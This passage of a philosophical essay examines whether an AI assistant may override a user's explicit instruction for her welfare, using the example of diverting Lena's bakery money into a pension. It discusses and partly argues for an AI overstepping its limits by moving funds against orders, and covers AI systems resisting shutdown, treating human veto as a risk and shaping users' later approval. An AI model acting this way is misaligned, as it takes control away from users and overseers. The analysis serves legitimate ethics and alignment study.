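If Lena judges perfectly, asking her is worth 8 points and overriding her is worth 4. Her mistakes make asking less valuable, and at an error rate of one in three, both are worth 4. Above that rate, the assistant would do better for her by acting alone. Even if she judged perfectly, asking would be worse for her than overriding if the delay lost her more than 4 points.

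If U is certain to be +10, asking a perfect judge is worth 10, the same as acting, and asking anyone else is worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a system is certain of a person's utility, asking her is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if people are only boundedly rational, a system has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Sometimes a system is right not to defer. In an example from the 2016 paper, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch.

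A flat error rate is a crude model of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead set the probability of approval at 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier judgment. This makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones. With β at 10, Lena would wrongly reject the +10 override 27 percent of the time but wrongly approve the −20 one only 12 percent of the time. Asking her would then be worth about 5.4, still more than overriding her. The model may overestimate her judgment, though, since people get little practice at large, one-time decisions like opening a bakery.

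The advantage of asking can also be tiny. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an assistant that is unsure whether its user, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. If her utility from it is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking immediately is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90 percent sure that she would like it, and booking is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that software may also mishear her answer. With the second range, mistaking yes for no, or no for yes, just over 1 percent of the time would make asking the worse option.

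Neth adds that an uncertain system designed to give special weight to the worst case might avoid asking for the information because the answer could mislead it. Developers may have good reasons to build such a cautious system, but its caution does not guarantee that it will ask.

### When the assistant's model of the user is wrong

The table assumes the assistant's probabilities are correct. If they are, disobedience can have advantages. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders. When the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of her is correct, the robot does best by following the preferences it has inferred rather than the literal order. In the long run, its advantage over an obedient robot is greatest for the people who give the worst orders.

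The result changes if the model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with such a model disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient, and still outperformed the one that always obeyed.

Suppose Lena's assistant represents her welfare by income, security and free time, and the bakery scores worse than the pension on all three. The pension then comes out ahead however the assistant weighs those goods, so the assistant will classify her instruction as a mistake no matter how often she repeats it. If she mainly wants to bake for a living, the assistant's list is wrong because it omits her main goal.

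As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot begin with a period of strict obedience, during which it checks whether the preferences it infers from a single order would lead it to carry out that order. If they often would not, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a fault that a test of predictive accuracy would miss. A system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one might appear to predict every order correctly, then perform the bad action every time.

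Carey also gives an example of the harm an undetected error can do. A system has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error in its formula for a person's reward. Independently, there is a 50 percent chance that a certain action would reduce her reward by 50. In the 5 percent of cases where both are true, the faulty formula gives a gain of 54, so the system takes the action even if she orders it to shut down. These cases lower her average reward by 2.5, and the most she can gain in any other case is 2, so no strategy gives her a positive average reward. If programmers hard-code the system to shut down on command, she can achieve an average of 0.9.

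Carey therefore favors a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, rather than relying on the system's own estimates of when to comply. A rule against moving Lena's money contrary to an explicit instruction would work similarly. A welfarist could support it on the same grounds as a firm rule of consent. If sound overrides left users 15 points better off and faulty ones left them 50 points worse off, users would do better on average under the rule if more than about 23 percent of overrides were faulty.

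Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch paper, disagree about whether better learning could remove the need for such a rule. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports their exchange. Yudkowsky argues that an uncertain system could resist shutdown, gather evidence until gathering more was no longer worthwhile, and then act on whatever it had inferred. Russell replies that the system would ask permission while it remained uncertain, and that it could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had initially given the truth a probability of zero. He adds that a system that was slightly wrong about human preferences would probably still serve people far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to specify a learning process that would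 get that close. According to Astral Codex Ten, their main disagreement is over whether a system could end up with a wrong model that it could never correct.

The same difficulty arises with Lena's records. After enough years, the assistant may estimate that her answer would add nothing. She loses nothing by not being asked if its model of her is accurate, but if the model is wrong, asking could save her from a bad decision. The assistant's own calculation gives it no reason to ask, because deferring to her only when it is uncertain protects her only from errors it already suspects.

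*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, goes further by considering a system that treats its goal as settled and assigns no corrective value to human oversight. For such a system, people's power to overrule it is only a risk to the goal. A correctly specified welfare goal would give the system a reason not to destroy the people it serves, but no reason to preserve their veto, because it could, without harming anyone, make them less likely to use it. This means that a system could pursue Lena's welfare without protecting her ability to say no. The argument does not apply to systems that remain uncertain about their goals, and Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common systems with settled goals are.

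### Whether later approval proves a benefit

Suppose that five years later Lena says she is glad the assistant ignored her. The override may have produced her approval as well as her pension, so her approval may be weaker evidence for the provider than it seems.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem. A standard model of AI decision-making scores every outcome with one fixed function, but in this one the person's standards can change and the system's actions can influence them, so the same event can receive different scores before and after the change. At 58, Lena might rate life with the bakery at 80 and life with the pension at 50. After five years of planning around the pension, she might reverse those ratings, whereas five years of baking might have confirmed them. Each choice would then look best by the standards it produced. According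 to the paper, existing alignment techniques may reward questionable influence in such settings. An assistant trained to maximize later approval would have an incentive to exert that influence.

Kanwal and Tran review psychological evidence that preferences shift in this way. In the studies, people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. But those people had made their own choices, so the findings may not apply to someone whose choice an assistant reversed. Resentment could even shift her preferences in the opposite direction. Kanwal and Tran also describe research suggesting that people's priorities change with age, so Lena might value security more at 63 whatever the assistant had done.

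A user's approval is evidence that an override helped her only if users are more likely to approve of helpful overrides than harmful ones. Suppose half of an assistant's overrides help users and half make them worse off. Later, 90 percent of the users it helped approve, but so do 80 percent of those it harmed. Learning that a user approves would then raise the probability that the override helped her from 50 percent to only 53 percent. A provider could look for better evidence by comparing users the assistant overrode with similar users it obeyed. If both groups were equally pleased with how things turned out, their approval would be little evidence of which policy was better. Complaints should be treated with the same caution, since a user can resent an override that helped her.

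A hedonist may rightly object that if Lena is happier, she has benefited, wherever the happiness came from. But to know whether she is happier, we would have to compare her present happiness with how happy she would have been at the bakery, which nobody can observe. She might have adapted just as well there. Her gratitude may also be a kind of forgiveness, which would make sense only if the assistant had wronged her.

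A good financial outcome is also weak evidence that overriding the user was a good decision. In the table's example, overriding without asking succeeds four times out of five, even though asking a discerning user would have been twice as valuable.

### Counting the value of deciding

An assistant can also overstate the benefit by leaving out what Lena loses when it takes a decision from her. Suppose it considers only her income, health and stress, and forecasts a welfare score of 82 with the pension and 60 with the bakery. If running her own life is part of her welfare, and losing this decision lowers her welfare by 7 points, the true score with the pension is 75. She gains 15 points rather than the forecast 22. Another user with a forecast gain of 5 and the same loss would end up 2 points worse off.

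Part of the loss may be practical. Lange discusses the worry that experts who always follow an AI will lose the skill to challenge it. Similarly, if the assistant replaced Lena's plans often enough, she might stop making them and lose the skill to plan. Evaluating overrides one at a time would miss this, because each might look harmless even if together they left her less able to manage her affairs. Measuring the loss would require following her over several years and checking how well she could make decisions without the assistant.

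A defender of paternalism can accept all of this and still favor the override. If the bakery failed, Lena might reach 67 with fewer choices than the pension would have given her, so concern for her agency could favor the pension. And if making her own decisions is only one part of her welfare, a large enough gain in another part can outweigh the loss of a decision. Someone could avoid that result by giving the loss so much weight that no gain could compensate for it, but that would be a right against interference stated in terms of welfare. It would need its own justification, because people sometimes let others decide for them in exchange for small benefits.

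### The case that remains

Suppose the fifteen points are real and the assistant knew about them in advance. They already account for everything Lena loses by being overridden, and they do not depend on her later approval. No one else is worse off, and the override does not encourage riskier overrides elsewhere.

Lena must also have heard everything relevant that the assistant knows. If honest information would have persuaded her to choose the pension, telling her would have given her 82 points instead of 75, because she would have made the decision herself. A welfarist should therefore want the assistant to explain before it acts, unless there is no time. The remaining case is one in which Lena has understood the assistant's explanation and still wants the bakery.

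This case is harder to construct on desire theories, because they give us strong reason to think that what a well-informed Lena wants is what is good for her. It is still possible if her choice conflicts with what she wants for her life as a whole. The case is easier to construct on hedonist and objective list theories, because on those views she can understand every fact and still choose the worse life.

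An assistant's confidence alone would not establish that its provider was in this situation, and such cases may be rare. But in such a case, asking Lena again would gain nothing, because she would refuse, while overriding her would gain fifteen points. Mill's argument would not support her refusal either, since here the assistant does know better. A welfarist should then endorse the override, and anyone who thinks it wronged Lena has to explain why without appealing to how well her life went.

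## Testing for disrespect towards the user's conception of the good

Liberal philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that the assistant disrespected Lena by treating her as unfit to run her own life, and that this wronged her even if it left her better off. They disagree about whether the disrespect consists of having a low opinion of her judgment, replacing that judgment, or appealing to her welfare after she had refused the benefit. Software may be able to replace a person's judgment without being able to hold an opinion of her, so the answer affects whether their explanation applies to an assistant at all.

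### From Rawls's citizens to Lena's savings

Rawls attributed two moral powers to citizens. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other, as quoted by Cholbi (2016) in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, is a capacity "to form, to revise, and rationally to pursue" a conception of one's own good. Lena exercises this capacity when she decides that baking is worth 40,000 euros to her and tells the assistant to pay. She would exercise it again if a year of early mornings persuaded her to sell the shop.

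Rawls thought people are equals if they have these powers to a minimum degree. Differences in skill above that minimum do not change anyone's standing, just as a voter who misunderstands economics still has one vote. So the assistant's better forecasts give it no higher standing than Lena in decisions about her life. But Rawls was writing about states, which can fine and imprison people who cannot easily leave, whereas Lena can cancel her subscription. Applying his idea to an assistant requires an argument that private parties can also fail to respect a person's capacity for a conception of the good.

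Shiffrin argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that substituting one's judgment for another person's, within that person's own domain, is an "intrusion into and insult to" the person's range of agency. On her account, this can happen through omissions and requires no force or threats. Suppose Lena asks for a list of shops to rent, and the assistant leaves out the cheapest because it expects her to take it and thinks she shouldn't. The assistant has made part of her decision for her because it ranks its judgment above hers, even though she keeps her money and legal rights and nobody has coerced her.

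Open argument is usually different, because someone who gives you reasons relies on your ability to weigh them. But it can still be disrespectful. Cholbi cites George Tsai's point that a person can flood someone with relevant reasons while pressing for a quick choice, leaving no time to think them through. An assistant could easily do this by producing forty pages on bakery failures and asking for an answer within the hour.

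Shiffrin begins her discussion of refusals with a doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call the doctrine paternalistic because the weaker party agreed to the terms. She replies that a court may refuse because it does not want to help one person exploit another. A court that refuses for this reason need not doubt the weaker party's judgment.

A provider could have a similar reason. If Lena's bakery were a franchise whose contract let the franchisor seize the shop after one late payment, the provider might decline to process her payment because it does not want to help run such a scheme. She might be annoyed, but she would have little reason to feel insulted. If it declined instead because it expected her to regret signing, it would be acting paternalistically. A provider could give the first reason while acting on the second, so it helps to ask whether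 it would have processed the same payment for a customer whose judgment it trusted.

### Quong's argument from moral status

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as trying to advance someone's welfare, interests or values in a decision she faces because of a negative judgment about her ability to make that decision well, assuming she has the relevant information. The paternalist need not judge her ability to be worse than his own. Cholbi reports that Quong was thinking of people who doubt someone's willpower without believing that their own is any stronger. For example, a smoker might hide a friend's cigarettes.

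Quong's argument can be set out as follows:

1. To treat a person paternalistically is to treat her as if, at least in this situation, she lacks the ability to pursue her own good rationally.
2. To treat a person as a free and equal citizen, others must recognize that she has Rawls's two moral powers, including the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good.
3. So paternalism treats a person as if, at least in this situation, she lacks the status of a free and equal citizen.
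4. It is presumptively wrong to treat a competent adult as if she lacks that status.
5. So paternalism towards competent adults is presumptively wrong.

If Lena has heard everything the assistant knows and still wants the bakery, the override meets both parts of the definition. The assistant aims at her welfare, and it disregards her instruction because it judges that she has chosen badly even with that information.

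The argument is weakest at the step to the third claim. The capacity Rawls described is general, and people who have it often make bad choices. A chess coach who sees a student about to blunder does not doubt that the student can play chess. The assistant could likewise conclude that Lena has misjudged one investment without denying that she can run her life. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) disputes the step for governments, arguing that a state does not deny or diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment about her abilities.

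A defender of Quong can answer that recognizing a capacity takes more than believing it exists. If everyone agreed that Lena could run her own life but reversed each decision they thought mistaken, she would have the status of someone with that capacity in name only. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument, because the offense is now setting her decision aside rather than holding the low opinion that led to it.

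*Paternalism at a Distance* also argues that general laws carry less risk of stigmatizing people than paternalism between individuals, because they discriminate less. A personal assistant is at the opposite extreme, since it can tailor its overrides to each user. Holding every customer's large withdrawals for a day would imply nothing about Lena in particular, but an override based on years of her records singles her out. Tailoring also spares customers who do not need protection, so a provider that tries to interfere with as few people as possible will tend to treat those few more insultingly.

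### Which of her powers the assistant displaced

Cholbi agrees that paternalism fails to respect a person's rational agency, but he wants to explain why some paternalistic acts are worse than others. He divides this agency into three powers. Recognition is the ability to see an option as worth considering. Discrimination is the ability to choose among the options one recognizes. Satisfaction is the ability to carry out the choice effectively.

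In *Identity Threat*, Cholbi gives the example of Tina, who wants her younger sister Ursula to attend Cachet University rather than Middling University. Once Ursula has decided she prefers Middling, Tina could mail Ursula's application too late, which interferes with satisfaction. Before Ursula decides, Tina could exaggerate the nightlife near Cachet, which interferes with discrimination. Or she could throw away Middling's brochures and change the subject whenever it comes up, so that Ursula hardly considers it, which interferes with recognition. Cholbi thinks Ursula has the least reason to resent the late application and the most reason to resent the missing brochures. The options a person recognizes limit what she can choose, and what she chooses determines what counts as carrying out her choice. Hiding an option also shows more mistrust than misdescribing it, since Tina does not let Ursula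 think about it at all.

The override in Lena's case resembles the late application, because the assistant diverts the money after she has decided. An assistant that overstated how often bakeries fail would interfere with discrimination. One that filtered everything about small businesses out of her news and messages for years, so that opening a bakery never occurred to her, would interfere with recognition. Filtering is the worst of these on Cholbi's ranking, though it may look the mildest because it contradicts no instruction, moves no money, and would never lead Lena to complain. Software can also filter far more thoroughly than Tina can by intercepting the mail.

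The ranking is less convincing about the override itself. In his longer article, Cholbi's example of interference with satisfaction is a mother, a recovered alcoholic, whose adult child has already decided not to drink. She conceals from the child a call from a hard-drinking friend. She shares her child's goal and doubts only the child's ability to keep to it, which is part of why Cholbi considers the objection to her conduct relatively weak. Lena's assistant does not share her goal and blocks the means in order to stop her from achieving it, so Lena has a stronger complaint than the child does.

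Cholbi also limits the ranking to interference with the same goal and sets aside other wrongs an act may involve. Tying someone to a chair to keep her from eating a dessert may be worse overall than lying about how it tastes, even though the lie interferes with a more central power. Taking control of 40,000 euros without permission is also serious, whichever power it displaces.

### Parry's right to control one's own good

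According to LSE, Parry's 2026 paper reinterprets the idea that paternalism offends against personal sovereignty. Joel Feinberg expressed the older idea by saying of a rash person's life that "it belongs to him and to no one else" (quoted in Arneson, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*). Parry interprets sovereignty more specifically, as a right to control how others use one's good, modelled on rights over bodies and property. In a 2024 talk, he argued that when people reject a beneficial intervention, others may not justify it by appealing to the rejected benefits.

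The provider defends the transfer on the grounds that Lena gained fifteen points, but she refused that gain when she repeated her instruction. The provider must therefore justify the transfer as though it had done nothing for her, and nobody would defend redirecting a customer's savings for no benefit. Even if the assistant rated her judgment as equal to its own and only wanted to give her more, it would be treating her as if she lacked a right that she has.

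*Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum 2024) criticizes an earlier version of Parry's argument on two grounds, one of which is that the comparison with property is obscure. The reasons to promote Lena's welfare are about her, but it does not follow that they belong to her or that she can cancel them.

The other objection is that the argument forbids too much. Van Oosterum adapts a case of Arneson's in which Tom, a competent adult, wants to end his life over a disappointment such as losing a job to a rival. Tom knows he will probably change his mind, but he refuses his friends' appeals. Most people think it is permissible for his friends to stop him. Parry might say that they wrong Tom but still do the right thing, like someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend to help a person hit by a car. But the injured person's need justifies breaking that promise, whereas only the benefit to Tom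 could justify stopping him, and his refusal has ruled out that justification.

Parry suggested to van Oosterum a weaker reading, on which using someone's good against her will is a wrong similar to trespass. If the benefit can still count in favor of the act, the friends' conduct is easier to defend. But the provider can then cite the fifteen points again, and Lena has a complaint of trespass to weigh against them.

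### A formal test for unjustified paternalism

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds a mathematical model on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. A person's resources, her characteristics and the conditions of her society determine which combinations of activities and states she can achieve. The set of these combinations is her freedom, Q. The subset Q* contains those that keep her above a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as health and control over her environment.

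A function v scores each combination b separately on each of the person's considered goals. London and Heidari distinguish these goals from her passing desires. The set M(Q, v) contains the combinations that no other option beats, where beating means being at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If Q′ and Q*′ are the corresponding sets after someone has interfered, the interference is permissible only if:

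- Q*′ is not empty, so she can still live above the basic minimum; and
- for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ such that v(b′) is at least as high as v(b) on every goal.

Suppose Lena has two goals, practicing a craft and being financially secure, and can score up to 10 on each.

| Option | Craft | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Open the bakery | 9 | 4 |
| Pay into the pension | 3 | 8 |
| Leave the money in a checking account | 3 | 6 |

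The pension beats the checking account, but neither the pension nor the bakery beats the other, so both are in M(Q, v). Once the assistant locks the money into the pension, only that option remains. Lena is still well above the basic minimum, so the first condition holds. The second condition fails because the pension gives her 3 for craft, while the bakery would have given her 9. Her extra security cannot make up the difference because the model never adds the two scores.

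London and Heidari thus reject the assumption behind the figures of 75 and 60, that everything in a person's life can be measured on one scale. A welfarist will point out that people do trade craft against security, so some trades must be better than others. Under London and Heidari's model, people can make such trades, but it is up to Lena to make hers, and she made this one by giving her instruction.

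London and Heidari also give four conditions for justified paternalism, three of them taken from Alan Goldman. In Goldman's example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train, and a friend who knows he wants to go uptown pulls him off. This meets all four conditions because the friend knows what the man would choose if he were paying attention, the man is ignorant of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the burden on him is proportionate, which it would not be if the friend injured him. Paternalism is unjustified if any condition fails. The override fails at least two, because Lena was not ignorant and the assistant had time to tell her what it knew.

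The two parts of the model can conflict. Suppose the assistant learns that the town lends empty shops to new bakers for free, so Lena could open her bakery and put all 40,000 euros into her pension. It signs the agreement and pays the money into her pension without telling her. This option scores 9 and 8, which beats every option she had before, so it satisfies the second condition and even meets London and Heidari's definition of assistance. It is also unjustified paternalism on their four-part test, because the assistant could have told her about the shop. London and Heidari expect unjustified paternalism to violate one of their conditions whenever the choice matters to a person's life plan, and this case is a counterexample. Their conditions are based on Lena's options before and after the interference, not on who chose among them.

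### Where the verdicts differ

All these accounts condemn the original override. They diverge when the details change, as the table shows.

| Case | Shiffrin | Quong | Parry | London and Heidari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays into the pension after Lena has heard its reasons | Disrespectful, because it replaces her judgment | Disrespectful, because it acts on a low estimate of her ability | A violation of her right, because she refused the benefit | Unjustified, because she was not ignorant |
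| A bank's assistant denies her a loan solely for her own good | Disrespectful, although she had no claim to the money | Disrespectful if it acts on a low estimate of her ability | The bank cannot use her good as its justification once she has rejected the benefit | No violation if the loan was never among her options |
| The assistant learns that the landlord is bankrupt and stops the payment while she is on a flight | Doubtful, because it has better information rather than better judgment | Not paternalistic, because she lacked the information | Depends on whether her instruction counts as refusing this protection | Justified if it knows what she would want and the burden is proportionate |
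| The assistant filters her news so that she never thinks of a bakery | Disrespectful, because it shapes her choice for her | Disrespectful if it acts on a low estimate of her ability | A violation, because it never consulted her will | A violation if a bakery would have served her goals, because information is one of her resources |

The loan produces the clearest disagreement. London and Heidari compare sets of options, so their two conditions miss a refusal that does not change those sets. Their model is therefore better at detecting damage to Lena's plans than contempt for her judgment.

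A welfarist can question all four accounts, because each assumes that the decision is Lena's to make. London and Heidari defend this assumption by arguing that everyone, whatever their goals, has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan. The welfarist will reply that this interest is part of Lena's welfare and that her 75 already includes it. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the interest is only something to promote or also gives Lena authority over the decision. Few people think a wise ruler would be entitled to fill in a voter's ballot, even if the ruler's policies would better satisfy her interest in self-government.

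### When the low estimate is true

Suppose the assistant is right that Lena judges investments poorly. Sarah Conly and other defenders of paternalism appeal to this kind of failing, and it is not obvious why acting on the truth should insult anyone. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, notes the argument that distrusting someone's choices need not be insulting, because everyone reasons badly at times.

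In *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, Enoch (2016) accepts that believing someone will choose badly is not morally objectionable if the belief is true and supported by the evidence. Some philosophers think a belief can require more evidence when the practical stakes are high, and someone might say the same about the risk of insult. Enoch argues that responses of this kind fail.

He thinks the wrong lies instead in acting on the belief. Van Oosterum explains this with an example that Enoch borrowed from Quong. A friend asks you for a loan, and you are sure he will spend it in a way that makes him worse off. Believing this does not wrong him, but you do wrong him if you refuse for that reason and dismiss him when he asks what business it is of yours.

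Enoch explains how a true belief can be an improper basis for action using Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, Ann, an exhausted banker, has to decide on an investment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, even though it is not evidence about the investment itself. Similarly, Lena's autonomy is a reason for the assistant not to act on its forecast in her place, even though it does not make the forecast less accurate.

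Acting on a low estimate of someone is not always wrong. An airline that rejects a pilot with poor eyesight does not insult him, because it has to decide who flies its planes. Lena's case is different because the decision was hers, so she could admit to being bad with money and still have grounds for complaint.

A practical advantage of this is that developers do not have to make an assistant ignore its users' weaknesses. The assistant can estimate Lena's reliability as accurately as possible and use the estimate to decide how carefully to explain a risk, but not whether her instruction counts.

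Cholbi instead thinks respect involves supposing that other people's goals rest on adequate reasons, even though human reasoning is imperfect, and requires honoring the boundaries between one agent and another. Critics may call that supposition make-believe when the evidence shows that someone reasons badly. The appeal to boundaries avoids this criticism, since a person can stay out of a decision without pretending that it was wise, and it brings Cholbi close to Enoch.

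Enoch's defense applies only to estimates based on good evidence. Begon warns that the threshold for counting people as competent can perpetuate existing mistrust of certain groups. If an assistant rated Lena poorly mainly because other first-time business owners of her age had failed, its estimate might be accurate about the group but overlook what she knows about baking.

Van Oosterum raises another difficulty. Exclusionary reasons normally defeat the reasons they exclude, however strong those are. If autonomy excludes welfare in this way, nobody may stop Tom for his own good. If a large enough benefit can outweigh autonomy, then autonomy is an ordinary reason and the idea of exclusion adds nothing. Exempting the gravest harms does not help much, because if death is exempt, it is hard to say why excruciating pain should not be. Van Oosterum would instead weigh autonomy against welfare.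 On that view, respect for Lena's autonomy counts heavily against the override, but the fifteen points still count in its favor.

### Disrespect from a system without attitudes

People usually feel insulted by someone who looks down on them, but a program may not have any attitude towards anyone. Quong's definition requires the agent to be motivated by a negative judgment, and Enoch's account also concerns the agent's motives. If software has no motives, neither applies to it directly.

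Cholbi offers a way around this by comparing paternalism to cruelty. Cruelty is easiest to explain by describing someone who knowingly causes pain, but people can also be cruel by accident or through ignorance. He likewise thinks people can act paternalistically without recognizing that they mistrust anyone, and he measures the wrong by the mistrust an act shows rather than the mistrust the actor feels. But someone who is cruel by accident is capable of intending cruelty, and software may not be, so applying the comparison to software takes a further argument.

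Lena's money could end up in her pension because a bug sends the payment to the wrong account, or because the assistant calculates a score for her judgment, finds it too low and redirects the payment. The bug may result from negligence, but it does not replace her judgment with anything. In the second case, the assistant would have obeyed her if her score had been higher, so her authority over her own money depended on a rating of her competence. Engineers could confirm this by changing the score and running the system again, without settling whether the assistant has attitudes.

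Rules can also demean people when nobody still holds the attitude behind them. A club rule that keeps women out of the members' bar is insulting even if everyone who voted for it is dead and the bartender is indifferent. Similarly, a system that obeys only customers with high scores gives other customers a lower standing.

How much this matters depends on why paternalism is insulting. Cholbi thinks it insults people because it intrudes on their agency, whereas he reads Nicolas Cornell as making the insulting message fundamental. If the message is fundamental, someone has to be responsible for it, most plausibly the company that approved the scoring rule. Lena's complaint would be weaker if the behavior had emerged in training without anyone choosing it. If the intrusion is fundamental, her complaint doesn't depend on anyone being responsible for a message, although someone must still have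 owed her protection from the intrusion.

Fox (2019) points out that which acts we should count as paternalistic depends on why we want the category. If we wanted it to identify people who deserve resentment, it might not include software. But someone judging Lena's case wants to know whether she kept control of a decision that was hers. To object on those grounds, they need only show that the system substituted its judgment for hers. An insulting attitude would be an additional wrong.

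### Mistaken conceptions of the good

So far the argument has assumed that Lena's conception of the good deserves respect whether or not it is sound. Perfectionists disagree. They hold that some ways of living are objectively better than others, and that this can be a reason to promote them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz wrote that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. Warren Quinn imagined someone who wants to turn on every radio she comes across, though she sees nothing good in having them on. A perfectionist can argue that respecting rational agency means respecting a person's ability to respond to reasons, and that deferring to her does not respect that ability.

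Few users resemble her. Perfectionists tend to value the skill and achievement involved in running a bakery, so many of them would side with Lena against an assistant that cared mainly about income. Still, a perfectionist could accept that the pension gave her the better life overall, and would then have to decide whether that entitled the assistant to impose it. Raz himself was wary of coercion because he thought it invades a person's autonomy and expresses disrespect, and he preferred governments to support worthwhile options. An assistant following his example could recommend better ways to live and leave the decision to Lena.

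A provider might claim that it isn't imposing anything on Lena because it is applying her own standards. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes correcting someone by a standard internal to her point of view, including that of her "true" or "ideal" self, from correcting her by an external one. The internal kind is easier to defend because it does not impose anyone else's values. But a provider can abuse it by attributing its own ranking to Lena's ideal self. London and Heidari warn that people are often too confident in their estimates of someone else's values.

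A harder case for liberals is a user who believes that a good wife obeys her husband, and who tells the assistant to transfer all her savings to him. A perfectionist would say that by complying, the assistant would help her submit to another person's will. London and Heidari's first condition gives liberals a reason to worry without ranking her ideals. If the transfer left her with no way to live above the basic minimum, she could no longer revise her plans. But London and Heidari also recognize that people sometimes knowingly choose to live below that minimum. They think respect limits how far society may stop such people, though society may reasonably prohibit extremely dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear. So an assistant would have grounds to check that nobody was pressuring her and that she understood the consequences. A perfectionist would think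 these checks miss the real problem, which is that obedience is a poor goal.

Even if perfectionists are right, somebody has to decide which conceptions of the good an assistant should treat as mistaken. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, then at DeepMind, argued that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Developers who encoded their own values would be imposing them on people who hold different ones. This concern grows with the number of users. A friend with a narrow idea of the good life may misdirect one person, but an assistant that had ten million users and overrode 1 percent of them would impose the same idea on 100,000 people.

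One method Gabriel considered was Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or values. Someone who might turn out to care most about craft, security or religious devotion would have reason to reject a rule that let an assistant's ranking of values prevail over their own. A welfarist could answer that people would allow overrides if they knew that overrides raised users' welfare by fifteen points on average. But that answer depends on a measure of welfare that the baker, the saver and the believer could all accept. Lena's example assumes such a measure, but a real provider would have to justify one to users who disagree about what makes a life go well.

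Deferring to users is not neutral either, since some people think important decisions belong to families or elders. But those users can tell a deferential assistant to consult their family or elders, and it would then be following their conception of the good. An assistant that overrides users whenever it ranks their choices too low gives Lena no comparable way to live by hers.

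## Testing for the loss of the user's part in the decision

Suppose the assistant rated Lena's judgment as highly as any customer's, and moved the money only because even people with excellent judgment tend to misjudge new businesses. She would have less reason to feel insulted, but she would still live for five years with the result of a decision she didn't make. Several philosophers think taking part in a decision matters apart from its result. They disagree about why, and only some of their reasons could give Lena a complaint against the assistant.

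### Mill on the exercise of choice

Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances best gets weaker as forecasts improve. The third chapter of *On Liberty* makes a different argument, that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make choices, and that these faculties improve with use, as muscles do. Someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, gather materials, decide, and then hold to his decision, while someone who lets others choose it needs only the ability to imitate. Mill accepted that guidance might keep such a person safe and lead him somewhere good. But he thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses, try court cases and say prayers.

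By this measure, Lena lost less than one might expect. She had weighed the lease, heard the assistant's objections and stood by her decision, so she had used most of the faculties on Mill's list before the money moved. She mainly lost the practice that running the bakery would have given her, such as setting prices, hiring staff and finding out which loaves sell. Chai and Railton add that acting on an expectation is always a kind of experiment, because the outcome may show that the expectation was wrong. Lena never got to run her experiment, which would at least have taught her something about her own judgment at 63 if she had been wrong about the bakery.

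But she can still make other decisions while saving for retirement, and a failing bakery might have left her too tired to develop at all. The growth Mill describes also results from choosing, so a welfarist can count it in her 75 points. Mill was himself a utilitarian, and in his chapter title he calls individuality "one of the elements of well-being".

Another passage is harder to fit into a score. Mill wrote that if a person has tolerable common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best because "it is his own mode", rather than because of the plan's merit. He then compares lives to coats and boots, which have to fit the wearer. An assistant that knew Lena well enough might find her a life that fit better than the one she chose. If her own mode matters for some reason other than fit, the comparison does not explain it.

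### Machines that live our lives for us

Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) suggests one explanation. He gave three reasons for not plugging in: people want to do things, not just experience doing them, they want to be a certain sort of person, and they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagined machines that would make up for what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn its user into whatever sort of person she wished to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result she would have produced. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us.

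Suppose the assistant had opened Lena's bakery and run it exactly as she would have, while she stayed at home. The town would have the same bread and she would have the same profits, but she would never have been a baker. The real override took more from her than a result machine would, because she did not choose the result either. She is still better off in one respect than someone in the experience machine, because her pension is real.

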